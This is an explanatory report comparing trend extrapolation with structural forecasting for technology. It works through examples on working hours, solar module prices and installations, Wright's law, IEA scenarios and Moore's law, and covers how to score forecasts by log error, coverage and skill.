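# Trend extrapolation or structural forecasting: choosing a method for technology and AI forecasts

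## Three kinds of forecast and how to score them

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a technology will arrive, how well it will perform and how fast people will adopt it. Many forecasters also predict its effects on work, prices and daily life. The modern practice arguably began with *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the U.S. Army Air Forces in 1945 (National Research Council, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). Private companies took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature and found no method that researchers generally accept as the best.

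Forecasters have a basic choice between extending a past trend and reasoning about how people, firms and governments will respond to the technology and change its effect. The difference shows in a forecast of how many hours a week Americans will work in 2056, thirty years from now.

### One question, three answers

The starting point is the average workweek on private payrolls, which was 34.4 hours in October 2026 according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

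The simplest way to forecast working hours is to assume that they will keep changing at their past pace. This is **outcome extrapolation**, which projects an outcome from its own past values. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the yearly projection of the US public pension system's finances, puts the fall in average weekly hours at 0.20% a year between 1969 and 2019. After thirty more years at that pace, the average week would be 32.4 hours.

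**Driver extrapolation** starts with the technological quantity thought to move the outcome. Here the driver is output per hour, which rose by 1.60% a year over the same half century. If it keeps rising at that rate, an hour of work in 2056 will produce 61% more than it does today. The forecaster then assumes a fixed link from driver to outcome. For example, if people want the same weekly output as now, they will need 34.4 ÷ 1.61 = 21.4 hours to produce it. John Maynard Keynes used the same driver in 1930 when he speculated that his grandchildren might work fifteen hours a week.

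A **structural forecast** replaces the fixed link with an account of how people respond. Higher productivity raises wages, which affects working hours in two opposite ways. An hour off now costs more in lost pay, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But people are also richer and can afford more time off, which is a reason to work less (the income effect). Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that the income effect is stronger, so people take part of each productivity gain as free time and the rest as goods. Krusell (2016), in *How much will you work in the future?*, used this reasoning to forecast that if productivity keeps growing as it has, a 40-hour week will shrink to roughly 33 hours in 50 years, a fall of about 0.38% a year. At that rate, 34.4 hours would fall to 30.7 by 2056.

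| Method | What the forecaster assumes | Weekly hours in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Hours stay where they are | 34.4 |
| Outcome extrapolation | Hours keep falling by 0.20% a year | 32.4 |
| Driver extrapolation | Output per hour keeps rising by 1.60% a year, and people want no more goods than now | 21.4 |
| Structural forecast | Productivity keeps growing, and people take part of the gain as free time | 30.7 |

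(The payroll survey counts hours per job, while the pension trustees count hours per worker, and some workers have two jobs. The mismatch is small. Measured per job, the historical fall is 0.16% a year, which would give 32.8 hours instead of 32.4.)

A little algebra shows why the driver extrapolation lands so far from the others. Write *g* for the yearly growth of output per hour and *e* for the percentage by which hours fall when output per hour rises by 1%. Then

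hours in 2056 = 34.4 × (1 + *g*)^(−30*e*).

Driver extrapolation, in the version above, sets *e* to 1, which assumes that every gain in productivity turns into free time. Between 1969 and 2019 hours fell by 0.20% a year while productivity rose by 1.60%, so the historical value of *e* was about one eighth. Americans used most of the gain to consume more. Outcome extrapolation doesn't need a value for *e*, because past working hours already reflect how people responded to past productivity. It works as long as they keep responding in the same way. Krusell's pace implies an *e* of roughly a quarter if productivity grows by 1.6% a year. Unlike the other two methods, the structural forecast includes a reason for its *e*, and therefore some idea of what would change it. For instance, Krusell expects no fall in hours if productivity stagnates.

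The reason behind a forecast can still be wrong or incomplete. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) summarises a study in which the standard economic model fails to explain why working hours have fallen so unevenly across periods, regions and social groups. The model leaves out power relations and women's unpaid work.

Working forecasters often mix the approaches. The pension trustees assume that weekly hours will fall by only 0.05% a year, to 33.9 hours in 2056. Their actuaries explain the choice in *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). That rate is close to the average for 1979 to 2007, so it is largely an outcome extrapolation from a chosen period. The actuaries also give structural reasons for keeping it small. They expect rising productivity to let workers take more leisure, but say longer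 lives may lead people to work more.

### What people mean by "extrapolation"

In technical writing, extrapolation usually has a narrow meaning. Tsai and colleagues define trend extrapolation as fitting a line or curve to past data and extending it. O'Reilly's textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* has a similar category of "direct" methods, which forecast a characteristic of the technology itself without explicit attention to its economic or social setting. Neither definition includes inferring the technology's consequences.

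In debates about technology, "extrapolation" often means driver extrapolation. Someone takes a curve of rising machine capability and infers how many jobs will vanish or how many hours will come free, assuming that employers, workers and customers will carry on as before. When the forecast fails, critics conclude that trends are a poor guide to the future, and defenders point to trends that held for decades. Both can be right, because the critics have found a fault in the fixed link between driver and outcome, while the defenders are talking about a series extended from its own past values. The failure of a 21-hour forecast would be no evidence for or against a 32-hour forecast made from the record of hours themselves. A fair comparison of extrapolation with structural forecasting therefore has to start with what the forecaster extrapolated.

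Assuming a fixed link between two quantities is sometimes correct. If the price of computing power halves, the cost of running a particular calculation also halves, however people behave. The assumption becomes unreliable when the outcome depends on people's choices, such as how many calculations they want to run at the new price.

### When people adapt

The fixed link omits what is usually called **second-order adaptation**, the changes in behaviour, prices or institutions that a technology causes and that alter its effect. For example, a forecaster looking at an early mobile phone might have counted the people who would pay its price for the few calls it allowed, and concluded that the market was small. But prices fell, so more people bought one. Each new owner gave everybody else one more person to call, which made a phone worth more and brought in more buyers. The National Research Council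 blames early misjudgements of the mobile phone, the personal computer and the internet on this combination of falling prices and network effects, and adds that the companies involved lost enormous amounts of business as a result.

Adaptation enlarged the effect of the phone but has reduced the effect of productivity on working hours, because people who could have worked less chose to buy more instead. A structural forecast therefore has to include the direction and approximate size of people's response. Shading every forecast downwards to allow for adaptation is not enough.

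### Scenarios are not forecasts

A **scenario** is a detailed account of one possible future. For example, someone might describe how American unions win a four-day week in the 2030s, how hospitals and schools reorganise their shifts, and how the average working week falls to 27 hours by 2056. The story may be coherent and useful, but it isn't an estimate of how likely a 27-hour week is.

Climate researchers have had to distinguish scenarios from forecasts carefully, because governments plan around their work. The UN's climate science panel, IPCC (2007), defined scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods of how the future might unfold". It separated them from forecasts, which give the outcomes the forecaster considers most likely, and from projections, which it defined as model estimates of a single element such as emissions or economic growth. A later poster, IPCC's *Mitigation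 scenarios relevant for policymaking*, repeats that scenarios are not predictions, projections or forecasts. Some scenarios start from a desired future and work out which actions would lead there, rather than describing where things are heading.

Other fields are looser. The National Research Council lists scenarios among the methods of technology forecasting, and some scenario authors attach a probability to their story. A scenario can be scored only if its author gave one. If the working week is 33 hours long in 2056, an author who described a 27-hour week without giving a probability has not made an error, because they never ruled out 33 hours. An author who gave the 27-hour story a 60% chance has made a forecast that others can check against the result.

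The pension trustees publish both sorts side by side. They call their middle set of assumptions their best estimate, which makes it a forecast. They also publish a low-cost set, in which hours rise by 0.05% a year, and a high-cost set, in which hours fall by 0.15% a year. These give 34.9 and 32.9 hours by 2056. The trustees intend the two sets to span a "reasonable range", but they don't attach a probability to that range, so nobody can say how often the actual figure should fall within it.

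### Scoring a forecast

The National Research Council argues that accuracy is not the only test of a forecast, and that a forecast succeeds if it helps people make better decisions than they would have made without it. That view is sensible for a manager but hard to apply from outside, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the forecast. Anyone can check accuracy, and three measures cover most of what a reader needs.

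The **log error** is the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value. Suppose one forecaster predicts that a country will install 200,000 heat pumps in a year, another predicts 50,000, and the actual number is 100,000. The percentage errors are 100% and 50%, although both forecasts missed by a factor of two. The log errors are ln(200/100) = +0.69 and ln(50/100) = −0.69, which are the same size. This is fairer, because percentage errors favour people who guess low. A forecast of a positive quantity can't fall short by more than 100% but can overshoot without limit. Log errors also suit quantities that grow or shrink at a steady percentage rate. If installations double every five years, both forecasts were wrong by five years of growth, one too early and one too late. For small misses, the log error is close to the percentage error, so 0.02 means about 2%.

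**Coverage.** A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, and coverage is the share of intervals that did contain it. If a forecaster publishes twenty 80% intervals, about sixteen should contain the outcome. If only eleven do, coverage is 55%. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about one time in a hundred, so the intervals were almost certainly too narrow. Fourteen would be weak evidence of a problem, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about one time in five. These odds assume that the twenty outcomes are independent. If a single recession upset all twenty forecasts, they are closer to one test than to twenty. Coverage should also be judged alongside the width of the intervals, since an interval from zero to infinity always contains the outcome.

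**Skill.** A forecast can have a small error merely because the quantity hardly moves. Skill corrects for this by comparing the forecast's error with that of a naive benchmark, the simplest forecast available. It equals one minus the ratio of the forecast's absolute log error to the benchmark's. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the benchmark, and a negative score is worse. Here are the forecasts of working hours again, scored against "no change" for two invented results.

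| Forecast for 2056 | Skill if the week turns out to be 33 hours | Skill if it turns out to be 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome extrapolation (32.4) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Driver extrapolation (21.4) | −9.4 | −1.5 |
| Structural forecast (30.7) | −0.74 | 0.83 |

The outcome extrapolation beats "no change" either way, and the driver extrapolation loses either way. A difference of three hours moves the structural forecast from worse than "no change" to excellent. A single result is therefore weak evidence about a method, and a serious comparison averages over many forecasts. Scores also depend on the benchmark. Another common naive rule is "the same growth rate as before", which on this question is identical to the outcome extrapolation. Against that rule, a structural forecast earns a positive score only if its account of people's behaviour adds something that the trend didn't contain.

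### Forecasts made after the fact

Scoring a thirty-year forecast properly takes thirty years. The usual shortcut is a **hindcast**, a forecast that uses only data from before some past date and is then checked against what happened afterward.

For working hours, outcome extrapolation did far worse than the naive rule of forecasting no change. On the actuaries' figures, weekly hours fell by 0.87% a year from 1969 to 1973 and by 0.53% a year from 1973 to 1979. With the 1979 level set at 100, extending that ten-year pace to 2019 gives a forecast of about 77. The actual level was about 97, because the fall slowed to 0.08% a year. The log error is −0.24 for the extrapolation and +0.03 for the naive forecast.

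A second attempt could use a longer run of years or flatten the trend gradually, and would probably come closer to 97, but whoever makes it already knows that figure. This is the main reason a hindcast is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, and the problem is especially serious for structural models. Krusell explains the unusual steadiness of American hours by a combination of the Reagan-era tax cuts, the growing number of women in paid work, stagnant wages for most workers, and the baby boomers reaching prime working age. A model built today can include all of these, but a forecaster in 1979 would have had to predict them.

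The data also bring hindsight into a hindcast. Statistical agencies revise their figures for years afterwards, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics recently adjusted its estimates of private-sector hours as far back as 1947, though only slightly. Someone hindcasting from 2007 with today's data is using numbers that nobody had in 2007. Even current sources disagree. The trustees' report puts the fall in weekly hours between 2007 and 2019 at 0.04% a year, and the actuaries' memorandum for the same report puts it at 0.14%. Finally, people tend not to publish hindcasts that failed, whereas a published forecast stays on record even if it fails.

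Hindcasts are still useful because they are often the only way to test a method on dozens of cases within a working lifetime. A researcher can limit these problems by fixing the rule first (how many years of data, which benchmark, which series) and then applying it unchanged to every series and starting date. Forecasting competitions go further by withholding the outcomes until entrants have submitted their forecasts.

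## Extrapolating a trend, with solar power as the example

A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used this record to show how to extend a cost trend and estimate in advance how large the error is likely to be. They tested the method on dozens of technologies and published a forecast of solar prices up to 2030. That forecast is now more than ten years old, so we can compare it with actual prices so far.

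### Making the forecast

The first step is to choose a unit that stays comparable over time. The price of a whole solar panel (or module) is a bad choice because panels have become larger and more efficient. The price per watt-peak, the capacity to generate one watt in full sunlight, works better because a watt is the same amount of power now as it was in 1980. Some technologies have no such convenient unit. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which improved so much that their prices in two different decades hardly refer to the same product. Prices also need correcting for inflation.

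A forecast of module prices covers only one part of a solar plant, and the cost of the rest has fallen more slowly. Module prices alone are not enough to predict the price of solar electricity, which also depends on sunshine, interest rates and local installation costs.

The next step is to take the natural logarithm of each year's price. If a price falls by the same percentage every year, its logarithm falls by the same amount every year, so the trend becomes a straight line.

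Two numbers then summarise the record. The **drift** is the average yearly change in the log price. Farmer and Lafond measured a drift of −0.10 for solar from the 33 yearly changes up to 2013, a fall of about 9.5% a year. Each year's change starts where the previous one ended, so the average depends only on the first and last prices in the record. The **noise** is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around that average. For solar it was 0.15, which is larger than the drift, so a 5% rise or a 22% fall in a single year would have been unremarkable.

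To make the forecast, start from the latest price and apply the drift once for each year ahead. Many people would instead draw the best-fitting line through all the past prices and extend that. The difference shows after a surprise. Suppose a shortage pushes this year's price 30% above the line. Someone extending the line expects the price to drop back to it. Farmer and Lafond take the higher price as the new starting point and expect the usual percentage fall from there. Their model is a **random walk with drift**:

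log price next year = log price this year + drift + random shock

In their tests it gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods.

### How wrong to expect to be

The shocks in a random walk accumulate, so the forecast gets worse the further ahead it looks. Farmer and Lafond derived how quickly. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead. Take the log error, divide it by the noise (so that volatile and calm technologies are comparable) and square it. The expected result is

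(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The plain *τ* in the second bracket comes from the accumulated shocks, one for each year ahead, and more data can't reduce it. The *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift. An estimate based on *m* changes is typically off by the size of the noise divided by √*m*. The forecaster repeats that error in every year of the forecast, so after *τ* years it has grown to *τ*/√*m* times the noise, and squaring *τ*/√*m* gives *τ*²/*m*. A longer history shrinks this term. The two terms are equal when *τ* = *m*, meaning the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back.

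The fraction in front accounts for the noise also being an estimate. With 33 yearly changes it equals 1.07 and hardly matters. With five it equals 2, and with three the formula divides by zero. Short histories therefore make forecasts less accurate, and a twenty-year forecast has a typical log error of about 14 times the yearly noise when based on five changes, compared with about 6 times when based on 33.

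Here is the calculation for the price of a solar module in 2026, thirteen years after the last price in the data:

- **Central forecast:** 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 13) = $0.22 per watt.
- **Standard deviation of the log error:** 0.15 × √(13 + 13²/33) = 0.64.
- **95% interval:** two standard deviations either way, which means multiplying or dividing by e^1.28 = 3.6. The result is $0.06 to $0.80.

(The factor of 1.07 would widen this only slightly.)

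Farmer and Lafond's interval is wider because they found that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, so the shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. The squared errors in their tests were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. They corrected for this with a parameter for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next, which they set to 0.63 to match the errors they observed. With the correction, the 2026 interval runs from $0.04 to $1.25. The same calculation for 2030 gives a 5% chance that modules will cost more than they did in 2013, which matches the published figure.

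Prices have fallen faster than in the central forecast. Woodwell Climate (2026), a US research centre, reports that solar prices fell 14% a year over the past decade. If module prices have kept to that pace since 2013, a watt now costs about 12 cents. This estimate is rough because the 14% describes solar prices in general, not modules alone. The central forecast was nearly twice the 12-cent estimate, a log error of +0.66. A forecast of no change would have had an error of +1.96, so the extrapolation's skill is also 0.66. The price is well inside the interval, but the top of the interval is thirty times its bottom, so the price was likely to fall inside it.

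### Testing the method on 53 technologies

Thirty-three years of solar prices contain only two separate fifteen-year periods, too few to show how often a fifteen-year forecast goes wrong. Farmer and Lafond therefore turned to other technologies. They collected cost records for 66 of them, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk, beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper.

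For each technology, they started from a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the date forward by a year and repeated this, which produced 6,391 forecasts in total. They used such a short history because many of the records covered only 15 or 20 years, and a longer one would have left few outcomes to check the forecasts against.

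Once Farmer and Lafond had allowed for the carry-over between years, the errors grew with the forecast period much as the formula implies. After they divided the errors by each technology's own noise, products as different as transistors and polystyrene had roughly the same error distribution. This is the justification for putting an interval around the solar forecast. The interval assumes that solar differs from the other technologies only in its drift and noise, which Farmer and Lafond call a bold assumption.

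The 6,391 forecasts are far from independent. For example, a forecast from 1970 to 1980 and one from 1971 to 1981 share nine years of shocks. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by simulating thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure and checking that the real errors resembled the simulated ones. The sample also consists heavily of chemicals, with records from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. In forecasts of more than about eleven years, costs tended to fall less than the trend implied, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

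They also tried longer histories. As they raised *m* from 4 to 16, errors shrank by about as much as expected if each technology's drift is constant. For costs, the longest record available was the best choice, and a forecaster who uses only the last few years discards useful information. This doesn't hold for every quantity. The first section's hindcast of working hours failed because the pace of decline changed, and a longer record might have helped there only by diluting the error.

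### Wright's law

The main rival to a time trend is **Wright's law**, after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. Under this rule, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything manufactured so far) doubles. In this report's terms it is a driver extrapolation, with production as the driver and price as the outcome:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^*ω*

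Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated *ω* at −0.38 for solar modules in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Since 2^(−0.38) is 0.77, the price has fallen 23% with each doubling of production.

Wright's law has a good record. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast 62 technologies with six rules, and Wright's law came first, narrowly beating a simple time trend (a generalised Moore's law). Lafond and colleagues later compared the two on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the actual production figures for the years ahead, a large advantage that no real forecaster has, and it still did only slightly better.

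The reason is that cumulative production is a running total, so booms and slumps in any one year barely disturb it. For most of these products it grows at a nearly steady rate. If cumulative production grows steadily at a log rate *r*, a cost that follows Wright's law falls steadily too, at *ω* × *r* a year. For solar, *r* was 0.318, and −0.380 × 0.318 = −0.121. The drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly from prices was also −0.121. (This is faster than the −0.10 above because their price record differs.)

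The two rules give different forecasts when the growth of cumulative solar production changes. If that growth halves, the time trend still forecasts a 70% fall in price over ten years, while Wright's law forecasts only 45%. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar would also need something like Wright's law, because a pure time trend forecasts the same fall in price however much anyone builds.

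That use depends on production causing the fall in cost. Lafond and colleagues stress that researchers have established that production and cost are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Some of the causation surely runs the other way, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) accept that experience doesn't lower costs directly, and treat it as an easily measured stand-in for things that do, such as research spending and effort.

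Applying the rule to a young technology also takes more judgement than the formula suggests. *The structure of technological learning* illustrates this with machines that split water to make hydrogen. A forecaster has to decide whether experience gained in one region, or with one design, lowers costs for the others. Different reasonable answers lead to quite different cost projections, even with the same percentage fall per doubling.

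### Trends against experts and energy models

Quick methods like these are worth using only if they forecast about as well as the alternatives, such as asking specialists. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on 2019 costs. It compared the ranges experts had given in structured surveys with forecasts from four statistical models, which were based on either Wright's law or a time trend and used only data available at the time. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

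The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods' central forecasts were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that policy, social and market forces brought structural change across the energy sector, which earlier trends could not have reflected.

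These results cover at most ten years and a handful of energy technologies affected by the same policies, so they are closer to one test than to six. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Experts may also do better with a different question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising, then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. The resulting ranges overlapped 83–100% with the actual costs of three energy technologies. The method is promising for technologies too new to have a trend.

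A second alternative is to model the whole energy system. Climate researchers do this with integrated assessment models, which simulate energy and the economy together and calculate which technologies firms would build to meet demand or a climate target. These models are structural in the sense of the first section, because in them cheaper solar leads to more building, which lowers the cost further.

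Their record on solar is very poor. Way and colleagues gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a 23% drop, while the actual drop was 80%. A forecast published in 2010 using plain Wright's law was far closer. Because it was made in advance, it is stronger evidence than a hindcast.

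Many of these models contain Wright's law themselves, and Way and colleagues blame their poor forecasts on limits that modellers added by hand. Without such limits, a model with falling costs and perfect foresight will build solar faster than is physically plausible. Modellers therefore capped the speed of construction and set floor prices for solar, but real prices repeatedly fell below these floors. The failure is strong evidence against treating a guessed limit as a fact, but little evidence against modelling how investors respond.

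More recent projections have the same fault. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, reviews 40 studies of solar, wind and battery costs, which contain about 150 long-term scenarios. According to pv magazine, a solar trade publication, today's prices already match about half of the cost projections for 2050.

One reason for caution is that a small circle of researchers produced most of the evidence in favour of trends. Farmer is an author of four of the studies above. Way worked with him on one of them and is also an author of the comparison with experts. The evidence that other methods underestimated solar is broader, because Vatankhah Ghadim's group reached that conclusion separately.

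### The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios

The best-known errors in solar projections concern the quantity installed, not the price. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year with scenarios for the coming decades. In the 2010 edition, the world was projected to reach 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2024. It reached that level in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. In the central scenario of the 2018 edition, yearly installations declined steadily to 90 GW by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. The world installed more than 600 GW in 2025 alone, according to IEA figures in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

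The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra charted successive editions and repeatedly found the same shape. As Koomey described in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, each new edition started from the latest, higher level of installations and then held installations roughly constant.

A forecaster in 2018 could have started from the same point, the roughly 100 GW installed worldwide that year, and applied a simple growth rate. Lafond and colleagues had just published a rate of 37% a year for solar production over four decades, and Farmer and Lafond quote 42.5% a year for solar energy use between 1983 and 2013. The table compares forecasts using both rates with the IEA scenario, whose figure for 2025 must lie between 90 and 100 GW, and with a forecast of no change. It takes the actual figure as 600 GW.

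| Method, from 2018 | Installations in 2025 (GW) | Log error | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | −1.79 | 0 |
| IEA central scenario | about 95 | −1.84 | −0.03 |
| Growth of 37% a year | about 910 | +0.41 | 0.77 |
| Growth of 42.5% a year | about 1,190 | +0.69 | 0.62 |

The growth rates did much better, but one overshot by half and the other by a factor of two. The overshoot grows quickly. At 37% a year, the world would install about 21,000 GW in 2035. Researchers at LUT University in Finland, who think the IEA is far too cautious, wrote in pv magazine that their modelled energy system, which runs mostly on solar by 2050, needs 63,400 GW in total. If the trend held, the world would build a third of that in 2035 alone.

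Growth has already slowed sharply. Installations in 2025 were only slightly above the 593 GW installed in 2024, and more than half were in China, where developers were rushing to finish before the rules on payment changed. Farmer and Lafond calculated in an appendix that if solar kept growing by 42.5% a year and total energy use by 2.6%, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. With the slowdown, that extrapolation no longer holds, and solar now supplies a few per cent. They presented it as a rough illustration without error estimates, and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from its exponential path.

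The world can use only so much solar power, so growth in installations has to slow as they approach that limit, which produces the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. Prices have no equally obvious floor, or at least nobody has located one correctly so far. A long price trend is therefore safer to extend than a long trend in installations. But if Wright's law holds, a slowdown in installations will eventually slow the fall in price as well.

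The IEA tells its critics that it was never forecasting. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (IEA, 2025) describes the 2025 *Outlook* as presenting "multiple scenarios, none of which is a forecast". This defence is partly fair, because the central scenario in 2018 followed from policies that governments had adopted or announced, and governments later did more. Under the rule in the first section, nobody can score a scenario without a probability, so the IEA's row in the table shows how the scenario performed for readers who used it as a forecast.

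The defence explains the direction of the misses less well. If the only problem had been unexpected policies, the IEA's scenarios with ambitious climate policy should have come out about right. Way and colleagues found that even the most ambitious of these, with the fastest technical progress, had solar costs well above what followed. In the most ambitious scenario of the 2022 *Outlook*, yearly installations peak at 657 GW in 2040, only slightly more than the world installed in 2024. The agency's projections of total energy demand have been largely accurate, so its trouble was with solar and other new technologies.

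The IEA also publishes an explicit forecast in a separate medium-term report. The 2025 edition forecasts about 3,600 GW of new solar between 2025 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). It can be scored like any other forecast. pv magazine also reports that one scenario in the 2025 *Outlook* again has yearly installations stalling at about the 2024 level, because fitting more solar into power grids is difficult. The flat line could be right this time, despite so many earlier misses, because it has a stated reason behind it and installations hardly grew last year.

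### Did the test leave out the failures?

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the records showed no statistically clear improvement. The 13 include crude oil, petrol, maize, sugar and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 13% a year. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which to drop. But a forecaster partway through the record would not have known which technologies would keep improving, and might have extended a promising trend that later stopped.

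They checked whether their results depended on which technologies they included by repeatedly removing half of the 53 at random, and the results barely changed. But this test can't show the effect of leaving out technologies that weren't improving steadily, because that exclusion wasn't random. The longer forecasts were slightly over-optimistic even for technologies chosen for their steady improvement, and adding the others back might well make this worse.

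Excluding the 13 technologies weakens the claim that an improving trend will persist, but it doesn't show that the method fails on technologies that aren't improving. The method estimates the drift from the data, so a forecaster using the nuclear record would have projected rising costs. The experts did not, and their forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

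A larger selection effect arose before any testing, because the records come from published studies of falling costs, and people seldom write such studies about products whose prices stayed the same. Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation, and that the improving ones are a select group. A new technology whose costs have fallen for three years may not belong to that group.

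A forecaster should be able to apply the test using only the data available at the time. For solar in 2013, the drift was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.15/√33 = 0.026, so the trend was nearly four standard errors from zero. With five years of equally noisy data, the standard error would have been 0.067, and the evidence for any trend would have been weak.

### Steps and waits

The other objection is that progress isn't smooth. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) argued in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* that a technology's performance stays level, jumps, and then stays level again. They found that a model with steps and waits made better predictions than smooth curves such as Moore's law.

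An invented example shows when this matters. Suppose a price halves at random, on average once every seven years, and otherwise doesn't move. Its long-run drift is −0.10 a year, the same as for solar. Someone who looks at only five years of data has a 46% chance of seeing no halving. In that case they would estimate zero drift and zero noise, and would forecast with complete confidence that the price will never change. Someone with 33 years of data has less than a 1% chance of seeing no halving. They would typically see between three and seven, and estimate a drift between about −0.06 and −0.15. Their forecast for next year would still be poor, because it would be a small fall, while the actual price would either stay the same or halve. Their forecast for fifteen years ahead would be reasonable, because the price would probably have halved several times by then.

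Farmer and Lafond's simulations support the same conclusion. When they added occasional large jumps to the ordinary shocks, errors grew mainly in short-range forecasts and changed little in long-range ones. Their forecast errors on real data showed little sign of such jumps, perhaps because a yearly average price combines the products of many manufacturers, who don't all improve at once. The objection is most serious for a technology with few producers and a short record, where a forecaster can easily mistake one recent jump for a trend.

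## Checking whether a trend will last, with computing as the example

The solar forecast assumed that prices would keep falling at the same average rate. Its error formula gives no warning that the rate is about to change. To judge that, a forecaster has to look at what keeps the trend going, and four checks cover most of it:

- **Effort:** What money, labour and equipment feed the trend, and how fast are they growing?
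- **Room to grow:** If the effort keeps growing at that pace, when would it take up an implausible share of the economy?
- **Nearest limit:** Which physical or economic limit applies to this particular quantity, and when would the trend reach it?
- **Broader measure:** If the trend does stop, can people get the same benefit by another route, so that a more general measure keeps improving?

Computing is a good test of these checks because several of its trends continued together for decades before one stopped.

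### Moore's forecast and his revision

An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Adding components at first lowers the cost of each one, because they share the cost of the silicon and its packaging. Past a certain number, though, so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, tracked the number of components at which that cost was lowest. It was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. He forecast that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

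Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild, drew his trend line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The error formula for solar gives a very wide interval for a ten-year forecast from such a short record. But he also looked for limits. At the precision manufacturers had already reached, 65,000 components would fit in a quarter of a square inch. Making fewer defective chips would take engineering effort but no new science.

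Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that the number of components had indeed roughly doubled every year. He then asked where the growth since 1959 had come from. The doublings in the last column are the base-2 logarithms of his figures.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | about 32-fold | 5.0 |
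| Cleverer circuit and device design | about 100-fold | 6.6 |
| Total | about 65,000-fold | 16 |

Moore saw no reason for chips to stop growing or for lines to stop getting finer. But he thought clever design could add another factor of four at most, because it had mostly meant removing wasted space and little was left to remove. Larger chips and finer lines alone give 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore said the new pace might be about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and this became the usual version of Moore's law.

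Revising the doubling time from one year to two greatly changed the long-run forecast. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that number every two years gives about 440 billion in 2026, while doubling it every year gives 83 billion billion. The largest processors today have a little over 200 billion, so the two-year rule is off by about one doubling in 55 years.

### Forecasts that chip progress would end

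People who forecast the end of this progress usually start from a real obstacle, such as the finest line that current equipment can print, and assume that nobody will get around it. In his 1975 paper, Moore expected no basic problems until lines were about a micrometre wide, which his trend would have reached around 1990. He didn't call this a limit, but anyone who treated it as one would have forecast the end far too early. Intel's lines were 0.35 micrometres wide by 1996, and the finest features on chips were about 0.03 micrometres by 2010.

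Progress may still have slowed. *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-run analysis of Wikipedia's list of processors, finds that transistor counts have doubled every 2.12 years since 1970. The doubling time is 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data and 2.44 in the later half. A slowdown of that size would cut a decade's growth from 28-fold to 17-fold, but the data are too scattered to rule out an unchanged pace (p = 0.16). The analysis therefore doesn't support the claim that Moore's law has ended or the claim that it continues at full pace.

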